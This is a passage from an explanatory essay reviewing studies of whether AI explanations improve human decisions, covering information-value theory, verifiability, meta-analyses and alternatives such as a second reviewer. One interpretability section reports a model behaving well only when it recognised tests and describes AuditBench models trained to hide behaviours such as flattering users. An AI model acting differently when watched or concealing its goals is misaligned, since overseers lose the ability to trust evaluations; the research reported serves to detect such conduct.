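The potential gain is 0.09, and the physician already captures half of it. The explanation adds 0.015, which is a third of the remaining 0.045.

The unused gain measures missing information, which is only one reason for bad decisions. If a physician got every case backwards, an ideal reasoner could recover the right answers by reversing the decisions, so the unused gain would be zero. An explanation that corrected the physician would still have a very large measured effect.

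### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Most explanations come from a fixed procedure that starts from the model's input and its answer. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

*R(input, answer, explanation) = R(input, answer)*

Their proof uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on comparing sources of information, but the reasoning takes only three steps:

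1. The input and the answer determine the explanation, so two cases that share an input and an answer also share an explanation.
2. Seeing the explanation therefore rules out no possibilities. The probability of disease is the same with or without it.
3. With the same probabilities, the reasoner chooses the same action and gets the same average utility.

If the reasoner has all the information given to the model, the AI's answer is redundant for the same reason. Similarly, the rules of chess and the position determine the best move, so an ideal player would have learned nothing from Thompson's table or from a good teacher.

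Real people are different, as a toy case shows. Suppose a label is 1 when two features differ and 0 when they match, and all four combinations are equally common:

| First feature | Second feature | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The ideal reasoner is right 100% of the time. A person who looks only at the first feature is right 50% of the time, because each value of that feature appears equally often with both labels. The hint "compare the two features" doesn't improve the ideal reasoner's accuracy, but it can raise the person's by up to 50 percentage points.

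The hint is the same for every case, so an ideal reasoner who had it but couldn't see the features would still score 50%. A researcher who valued an explanation by how well it predicts the right answer on its own would therefore discard the hint. Guo and colleagues separate the information that an explanation contains from the information that people must still extract from the case. With the hint, all 50 points come from information that people must still extract.

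### What the theorem assumes

Guo and colleagues conclude that offering people an explanation "assumes irrationality". That word is harsh, because the ideal reasoner has unlimited time and knows exactly how inputs relate to outcomes. A newly qualified doctor who doesn't know the statistics of every possible X-ray isn't being irrational.

The theorem also assumes that the person sees the whole input. A customer who doesn't know what a bank has recorded about them could learn something from an explanation, however well they reason. The explanation can't draw on other evidence about the state, so the theorem doesn't cover a comment from a colleague who has examined the patient. The model also has to be fixed. If the question is which of two models produced an answer, a description of the model's internal activity may provide evidence that the input and the answer don't.

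Where the assumptions hold, any benefit from an explanation must come from helping people use information they already have. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of reasoner who could benefit. One perceives the information in a case imperfectly, and an explanation can make some of it easier to extract. The other has accurate beliefs but often chooses badly, and can use an explanation to judge whether to go along with the AI. Someone who knows nothing about the task or the AI has no basis for assessing an explanation, and can benefit only from direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right. This may be why a plain statement of the AI's accuracy worked so well for the hotel reviews, where people working alone did little better than guessing.

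### Letting people check the answer

An explanation can also make an answer easier to check than it was to find. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce synergy only to the extent that they do this. In its main example, an AI judges whether there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. People can accept the paths that work and save their effort for the mazes where the AI's path fails. However, a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no way through.

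A slightly different question can make the same explanation nearly useless. If people have to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit hardly helps, because they must still find the way to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to all three exits would produce synergy. Even then, people would have to trust that each path was the shortest.

Most explanations in experiments are more like the highlights on a review than like a path. Highlights show which words influenced the AI, but a reader can agree that "engaging" is a positive word and still not know whether the whole review is positive. Fok and Weld classified 29 results from published studies. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three did, but people also achieved synergy when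 they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

This perfect fit is less impressive because Fok and Weld were classifying studies whose results were already published. At least one classification now seems doubtful. They judged that written arguments about logical reasoning questions from a law-school admission test didn't let people check the answer. But in the later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5's arguments about questions from the same test helped students both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Whether people can check an argument presumably depends on how well it's written as well as on the type of task.

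Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people check the AI's answer, because explanations may be correlated with whether the AI is right. Suppose an AI's explanations cite a blood test in half of all cases, and the AI is right in 90% of those cases and 50% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 70%, the same as that of a doctor working alone on either kind of case. The doctor can achieve synergy without checking any answers by following the AI only when it cites a blood test, which raises their accuracy to 80%.

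Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, so they could count the mention of a blood test as weak verification. But if any evidence that an answer is right counts as verification, the claim that useful explanations allow verification becomes true almost by definition. The narrower claim, that explanations help most when checking is much easier than solving, is more informative and fits the maze and law-school results well.

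### Estimating the ceiling on real tasks

The potential gain is easy to calculate for an invented example but hard for real X-rays, because no two are identical. A reasoner could memorize that a particular image came from a sick patient and get that case right without knowing anything about the disease. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar cases into groups and letting the ideal reasoner see only the group. Grouping discards detail, so people who see the full image or text could in principle beat the estimated ceiling. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend showing people the same simplified information in experiments. Participants in the review experiments saw the full texts, so the ceilings for those tasks are not strict limits.

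The biopsy example uses hospital records and chest X-rays, and defines the disease as a heart problem that shows up in blood tests. The potential gain was about 0.12, on top of a baseline of about 0.5. If the baseline is to biopsy nobody, a gain of 0.12 means that for every 100 patients, 24 more sick than healthy people get a biopsy.

The unused gain was also about 0.12, so the simulated decisions captured almost none of the available information. No doctor made these decisions; Guo and colleagues generated them by applying a rule to findings in radiologists' reports, which the radiologists had not written to predict blood tests. Guo and colleagues also didn't test whether any explanation would have improved a real doctor's decisions. The example therefore shows that the X-rays contain useful information, but not that doctors are missing it.

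The review experiments had real participants. On hotel reviews, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the potential gain, which left plenty of room for the improvements that followed. On product reviews, most explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Highlighting the word "terrible", for example, adds little for someone who has just read the review. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this lack of effect if used before the experiment.

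They made this prediction after the results were known, and it doesn't follow from their theory. An explanation can contain no new information and still help people use the information they already have, as the hint about comparing features does. The hotel experiment may include another example, since highlighting words at random also raised accuracy. A small unused gain would be a better reason to expect a small effect than the explanation having little information of its own.

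### Designing an explanation around what people miss

Even so, it makes sense to find out what people already know before choosing what to explain. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, tested this with 421 people who guessed the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Everyone saw six facts about each house, but the researchers disguised two, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" with altered numbers. One AI used all six facts, while another, about equally accurate, used only the four that people could understand.

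Some people saw just the estimate. Others also saw a standard explanation called SHAP, which shows how many dollars each fact added to or subtracted from the estimate. A third group saw SHAP with highlights on the facts that gave the AI information people tended to lack, which the researchers had identified from an earlier group's guesses. With the six-fact AI, people's errors fell by the following amounts, measured in percentage points of the house price:

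| Shown with the six-fact AI's estimate | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.96 | 5.50 to 6.42 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47 to 6.28 |
| SHAP with highlights | 6.94 | 6.50 to 7.38 |

The estimate alone produced most of the improvement. SHAP added nothing, and the highlights added about one point. The comparison is sound because all three groups saw the same estimates, although the researchers had made it easier for explanations to help by hiding two facts from people but not from the AI.

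With the four-fact AI, the highlights seem to have done harm. People who saw them reduced their errors by only 5.31 points, while the average across all three groups with this AI was 5.96. If the groups were about the same size, the two groups without highlights averaged roughly 6.3. People could already interpret the facts highlighted with this AI, so the highlights may have distracted them.

This reversal also helps with a problem from the hotel experiment, where any highlights might have raised trust. People who saw highlights on houses were also told that the model had information humans lacked, which could easily have made them trust it more. But those who saw the four-fact AI's highlights were told the same thing and improved less, so extra trust is unlikely to explain the whole gain with the six-fact AI.

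### Auditing a model through its internal activity

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal activity. One of their main tools is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature is active for one recognisable kind of text, such as insults or legal language. Researchers have often judged autoencoders by how accurately a few features reproduce the original activity, but this accuracy has no direct connection to any decision.

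Guo and colleagues turned this into a decision task. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. For each test text, they picked one of the models at random and had it continue the text. The judge decided from the text and its continuation whether the model was the one trained on toxic comments. In some conditions, the judge also saw descriptions of the one to five most important features.

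| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

By their estimate, three features already contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner could use, so the judge could have gained much more than it did. The gains are also measured per text, so an auditor who examined hundreds of texts from one model might gain more than these figures.

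However, the judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, and it had also written the descriptions of the features. A person might find those descriptions more or less helpful, so the results don't show that the features meet Michie's standard.

The theorem may not apply to this audit either. The researchers assigned texts to models at random, so the text alone can't show which model was used, but the continuation can. The features may also help identify the model, if they reflect that particular model's activity. An explanation could then help even an ideal reasoner, so looking inside a model might be worthwhile in an audit.

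### The turn to concrete tasks

Some interpretability researchers have reached a similar position from experience. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and would measure progress on concrete tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by reducing their approximation error, but later found it couldn't say how useful a given reduction was. Practical tests were more informative. Detectors built from autoencoder features mostly did no better than other detectors on unfamiliar data, though the team had hoped they would. Autoencoders were useful, however, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

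One of the team's examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. This matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model. The method that worked best was very simple. It compared the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it.

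These tasks don't always test explanations, though. Researchers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested without anyone understanding the model better. The team recommends, as an example to follow, an exercise that is closer to Michie's standard. Researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a large version of this exercise with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country, and the researchers had trained it not to admit this. The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and use one other tool before submitting ten guesses.

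| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Automatically varied text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Automatically varied openings that the model's answer had to start with | 51.6% |
| A change to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model, and the attempt to increase honesty made the investigator considerably worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also found tools that revealed good evidence in separate tests but didn't help the agent. The agent used some of them too little, couldn't tell signal from noise in others, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap". It resembles the gap that Guo and colleagues found between the information features contain and what a judge gets from them. In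 both studies, a language model failed to make full use of the information, and we don't know how large the gap would be for human auditors.

### Fairness as a task

One objection is that explanations have purposes other than improving the reader's decisions. Fok and Weld limit their own argument to individual decisions, and suggest that explanations may be more useful for debugging, legal compliance and scientific discovery. Guo and colleagues reply that any use can become a decision task if there is a true state of affairs and someone is uncertain about it.

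Fairness is a good test because an explanation might make decisions fairer without making them more accurate. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people in the United States decided whether to grant parole to candidates based on real criminal records. They decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how racially biased the AI was. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right half the time.

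| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Gap in accuracy between male and female candidates | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |

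Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer. But they measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time and judges four men and four women will have an average gap of about 27 points, as the last row shows. The reported gaps shrink about as fast as they would by chance alone. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found no such problem, but a repeat with equal numbers of decisions in each condition would be much more convincing.

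They also report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% to 63%, but this result has a similar weakness. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so if people were right 60% of the time, more than half of all their refusals must have been correct. An average of 45% can only come from counting people who refused very few candidates as much as everyone else.

The study shows that fairness can be scored. Fitting it into the framework takes some care because a gap between groups exists only across a set of decisions. The "action" would have to be the full set, much as it is an entire debugged model in another of Guo and colleagues' examples. Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap, since the framework can't determine this tradeoff.

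### Contesting a decision and making discoveries

Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that nobody can assess an explanation method without first specifying what it should explain, to whom and for what purpose. In one example, a bank tells an applicant, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Buchholz considers this suitable for someone who wants to contest the decision but not for someone who wants a loan in future. The statement describes how the model treats income but leaves out how a change in income might be connected to other changes in the applicant's circumstances. For instance, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more might be refused for having a new job.

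Each purpose involves a different task. To contest the decision, the applicant has to judge whether the bank made a mistake and so whether to appeal. Suppose the bank recorded an income of £36,000 instead of £63,000. An explanation that mentions the £36,000 makes it obvious that the applicant should appeal. It would help even an ideal reasoner, who couldn't otherwise know what the bank had recorded. To get a loan later, the applicant has to judge whether earning more would change the answer. The same explanation could lead them to take a worse job for higher pay that wouldn't get them the loan. So an explanation can help with one task but not the other, as Buchholz's argument implies.

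Scientific insight is harder to define as a task in advance. A researcher can test whether an explanation helps people predict the result of an experiment nobody has run, which is close to what King recommends. But the most valuable discoveries may have uses no one foresees. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said how their work would change the world, and that demanding a practical benefit steers people away from deep questions.

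Google DeepMind's team allows for curiosity-driven research, but recommends setting a time limit and then finding a task that would show whether the insight is real. The team aims for two weeks in its own work and says the best limit will vary. Two weeks is very short for basic science, but the time limit isn't essential to the idea. The test can come long after the discovery, and it can be any prediction that might turn out false.

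### What the standard still excludes

If fairness, appeals and discoveries can all become tasks, there may be so many to choose from that nearly every explanation would improve one of them by luck. Researchers therefore have to name the task before they see the results, just as they have to name the group of people. They don't always need to specify an exact utility. For a yes-or-no state such as disease, Guo and colleagues compare sources of information at every threshold for acting, from operating at a 1% risk to waiting for 99%. A source that does at least as well as another at every threshold is at least as good for any decision about that disease.

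Utility depends only on the action and the true state, so a clear, reassuring or even true explanation has no value unless it changes what someone does. Without this restriction, designers could award points for user satisfaction, and any pleasant text would pass the evaluation.

It also means that the standard assigns no value to giving people reasons they are owed. A prisoner who is refused parole may have a right to know why, even if he cannot appeal and has nothing left to decide. European data-protection law includes a provision that Fok and Weld describe as a right to explanation. Inventing a task for the prisoner would not solve this, because the parole board would owe him the true reason even if a false one led him to make better choices.

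## Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

Many of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit or harm. A meta-analysis produces a more precise estimate by combining many experiments on a common scale. The usual scale is the *effect size*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people alone average 60%, people with AI average 65%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, the effect size is 0.5. A *pooled* effect size is the average of the experiments' effect sizes, with more weight given to the more precise results.

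Researchers also look for *moderators*, which are features of a study, such as the type of task, that are associated with larger or smaller effects. Nobody assigns these features to studies at random, so some other difference between the studies may explain the association.

### No difference in 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some later papers wrongly call the 370 effect sizes "studies", but an experiment that tests several displays produces several effect sizes.

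People working with AI did better than people alone (pooled effect 0.64), which is called augmentation. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (effect −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so on average there was no synergy.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On photographs of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging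 when to trust the AI.

Explanations made no significant difference:

| | With an explanation (142 effect sizes) | Without (228 effect sizes) |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Synergy | −0.25 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on other questions, such as how to divide the work. The null result is fairly informative. If the two averages are independent, the published intervals put the difference in augmentation between −0.20 and +0.14. With a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the used-car example, the upper limit is a gain of less than two points.

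That limit applies only to the average, though, and only if the studies with explanations were otherwise similar to those without. The published variance implies that the true augmentation effect ranged from about −0.6 to 1.9 across settings. Explanations could have helped in some settings and done harm in others without changing the average much.

### A difference in 2026

The same three researchers have since automated the process in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The analysis covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier one. By 26 October 2026 it included 420 papers.

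| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation | 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Synergy | −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |
| Augmentation when the AI explained itself | No significant difference | Greater (p = 0.002) |

The last row seems to reverse the earlier result, and the change could be real. A language model can give an argument that people can follow and check, which a heatmap can't. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT-5's explanations of law-school questions raised accuracy by 24 points. The two analyses also conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier one did not rule out a small benefit and the newer one has far more data to detect one.

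Vaccaro and colleagues tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as exploratory. But p = 0.002 would remain significant after a standard correction for twenty tests, so chance is not the main worry either.

The bigger problem is that augmentation compares people who have the AI with people working alone. Suppose one laboratory runs the used-car experiment, in which people score 60% alone, 75% with the AI's answer and 72% with the answer and an explanation. Another laboratory tests a weaker AI that gives no explanations, and its participants improve from 60% to 66%. The gain over working alone is 12 points with the first AI's answer and explanation, and 6 points with the second AI. A moderator analysis of these two conditions would associate explanations with greater augmentation, even though adding an explanation lowered scores by three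 points in the only experiment that tested one.

Something like this could easily have happened in the real data. Augmentation was greater where the AI was better than people, and the AI's advantage was concentrated in decision tasks. If researchers attach explanations to decisions more often than to essays or computer code, explanations will be associated with greater augmentation even if they have no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their separate tests can't isolate the effect of one such feature from that of another.

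Explanations are also harder to define when the AI is a chatbot, since its answer often includes its reasons. A second AI agent checked the data from 30 papers and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues say they still need larger audits to find out how often the agents misclassified features such as whether the AI gave an explanation.

### What randomisation adds

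Studies differ in the AI's accuracy, the task and the type of participant. Showing everyone the same AI's answers and randomly choosing who also sees explanations keeps all three alike in both groups, so these differences don't affect the comparison.

The control group also has to see the AI's answer, as in the used-car example. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an AI's prediction alone improved people's accuracy, and adding an explanation had no significant further effect.

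Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled comparisons between AI advice with explanations and AI advice alone, with 7,706 participants. People given explained advice did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains from explanations, so the true benefit may be even smaller. Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, such as rankings of the most important facts and examples of similar cases.

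Haag's analysis is better evidence about explanations than either analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, because it compares explained advice with the right control. But it covers only tasks in which people choose between set options, and its small average effect is weak evidence about the best explanations that current language models can write.

Direct comparisons with language models have given mixed results. In one experiment, people screened entries to a competition for projects with social benefits. They worked alone, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, or with the recommendation and a written reason. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the company Okoone, reports that the recommendations brought people's decisions closer to those of four experts, but adding reasons did not. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more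 harm than good*, the reasons made people more likely to follow the AI, particularly when it recommended rejection. The law-school questions had right answers and arguments that people could check, but whether a project deserves to pass is more a matter of opinion, and a reader may be unable to tell a good reason for rejecting it from a merely fluent one.

Vaccaro and colleagues could get closer to an answer with papers they have already collected. Some of the experiments presumably tested the same generative AI with and without explanations, and pooling the differences *within* those experiments would rule out most other possible causes of the result.

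### Feedback and learning

Another response to the 2024 result is that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers and recorded how each experiment was run. A typical participant attended one session, judged about 30 cases and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback on the correct answers.

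An explanation may be of little use to someone who never learns whether the AI was right. A doctor might notice that the AI often cites a shadow on the X-ray, but without knowing the outcomes, the doctor can't tell whether the AI is more or less reliable in those cases. The lack of feedback could also matter for theories in which explanations work gradually. For instance, thirty cases without feedback would be a poor test of Tong's (2026) argument, in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, that explanations help people and AI adapt to each other and build a shared understanding of the task.

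Among conditions with explanations, synergy did differ according to whether people had feedback:

| Conditions with explanations | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The estimated difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. There was no evidence that feedback made a difference in conditions without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations are useful for synergy only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

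That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. None of the experiments varied whether people received feedback, so feedback has the same weaknesses as a moderator that explanations have. In the researchers' list, only four of the ten papers with feedback also gave explanations. One of those four, by Bansal and colleagues, supplied 36 effect sizes from reviews and law-school questions. Their choice of cases made synergy easier to achieve, and on beer reviews people achieved it without explanations. A positive figure for feedback with explanations therefore doesn't show that the explanations contributed anything.

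The idea is plausible enough to deserve a proper experiment. Four groups would all see the AI's answers, with or without explanations and with or without feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations should raise scores more in the groups with feedback. A last round without the AI could show whether people had learned to do the task better themselves, which is what Michie asked for.

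### Asking a second person instead

People can also benefit from an AI without seeing its answer or any explanation. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, decides between them.

If all three make their mistakes independently, each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *a*, then

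*accuracy = pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree and the second person sides with whichever is right. For the beer reviews, with *p* = 0.82 and *a* = 0.84, the formula gives 92%. The procedure actually reached about 89%, presumably because people and the AI tend to find the same reviews difficult. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again.

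Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on data from earlier experiments, using every possible pair of people who had judged a case without help. They compared its accuracy with that of people in 16 conditions described as explained AI. It did better in 11, about equally well in 2 and worse in 3. The 16 conditions are quite different from one another:

| What people saw in the earlier experiment | Better | Similar | Worse |
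|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions: the AI's answer and an explanation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Product reviews: the AI's answer and an explanation | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Hotel reviews: the AI's answer and an explanation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Hotel reviews: the AI's answer with random highlights or a statement of its accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hotel reviews: highlights or examples without the AI's answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The three wins in the last row are weak evidence about explained advice, because those people never saw the AI's answer, while the procedure uses it. That leaves eleven comparisons with advice that came with a real explanation, and eight of them were wins. Berger and colleagues seem to have counted a win whenever a lead of more than one percentage point was more likely than not, which is a low bar. Only the win for skin lesions has an interval that excludes zero. The other seven wins, all on product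 reviews, were leads of about one to two points, and they all depend on the same two groups of unaided people. If those people were unusually good at the task, all seven leads are too large.

The procedure also used more labour, an average of 1.2 to 1.5 people per case, compared with one for explained advice. Some of its lead may come from the additional person rather than from keeping the judgments independent. A fairer test would also add a second person to the cases with explained advice, for example whenever the first person overrules the AI.

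Even so, the result sets a higher standard for explanations whose only claimed benefit is accuracy. Such an explanation has to do more than improve on the AI's answer alone if a hospital could get more correct diagnoses by hiding the answer and occasionally asking a colleague. Its main advantage is then its price, since showing an explanation costs very little and a second dermatologist's time is expensive. An explanation that also teaches people something, or helps a patient contest a decision, has a further justification that this comparison doesn't measure.

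Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes get through. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary AI advice, mostly without explanations. The procedure was about 10 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Where the AI's mistakes do much more harm than other mistakes, it may still be better to show people the AI's advice and let them overrule it.

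All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where a second person settles disagreements little better than chance. The formula gives an accuracy of about 69%, below the 72.5% that people reached with the AI's answer and shaded highlights. But the AI alone was much more accurate than either method, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have used the AI alone.
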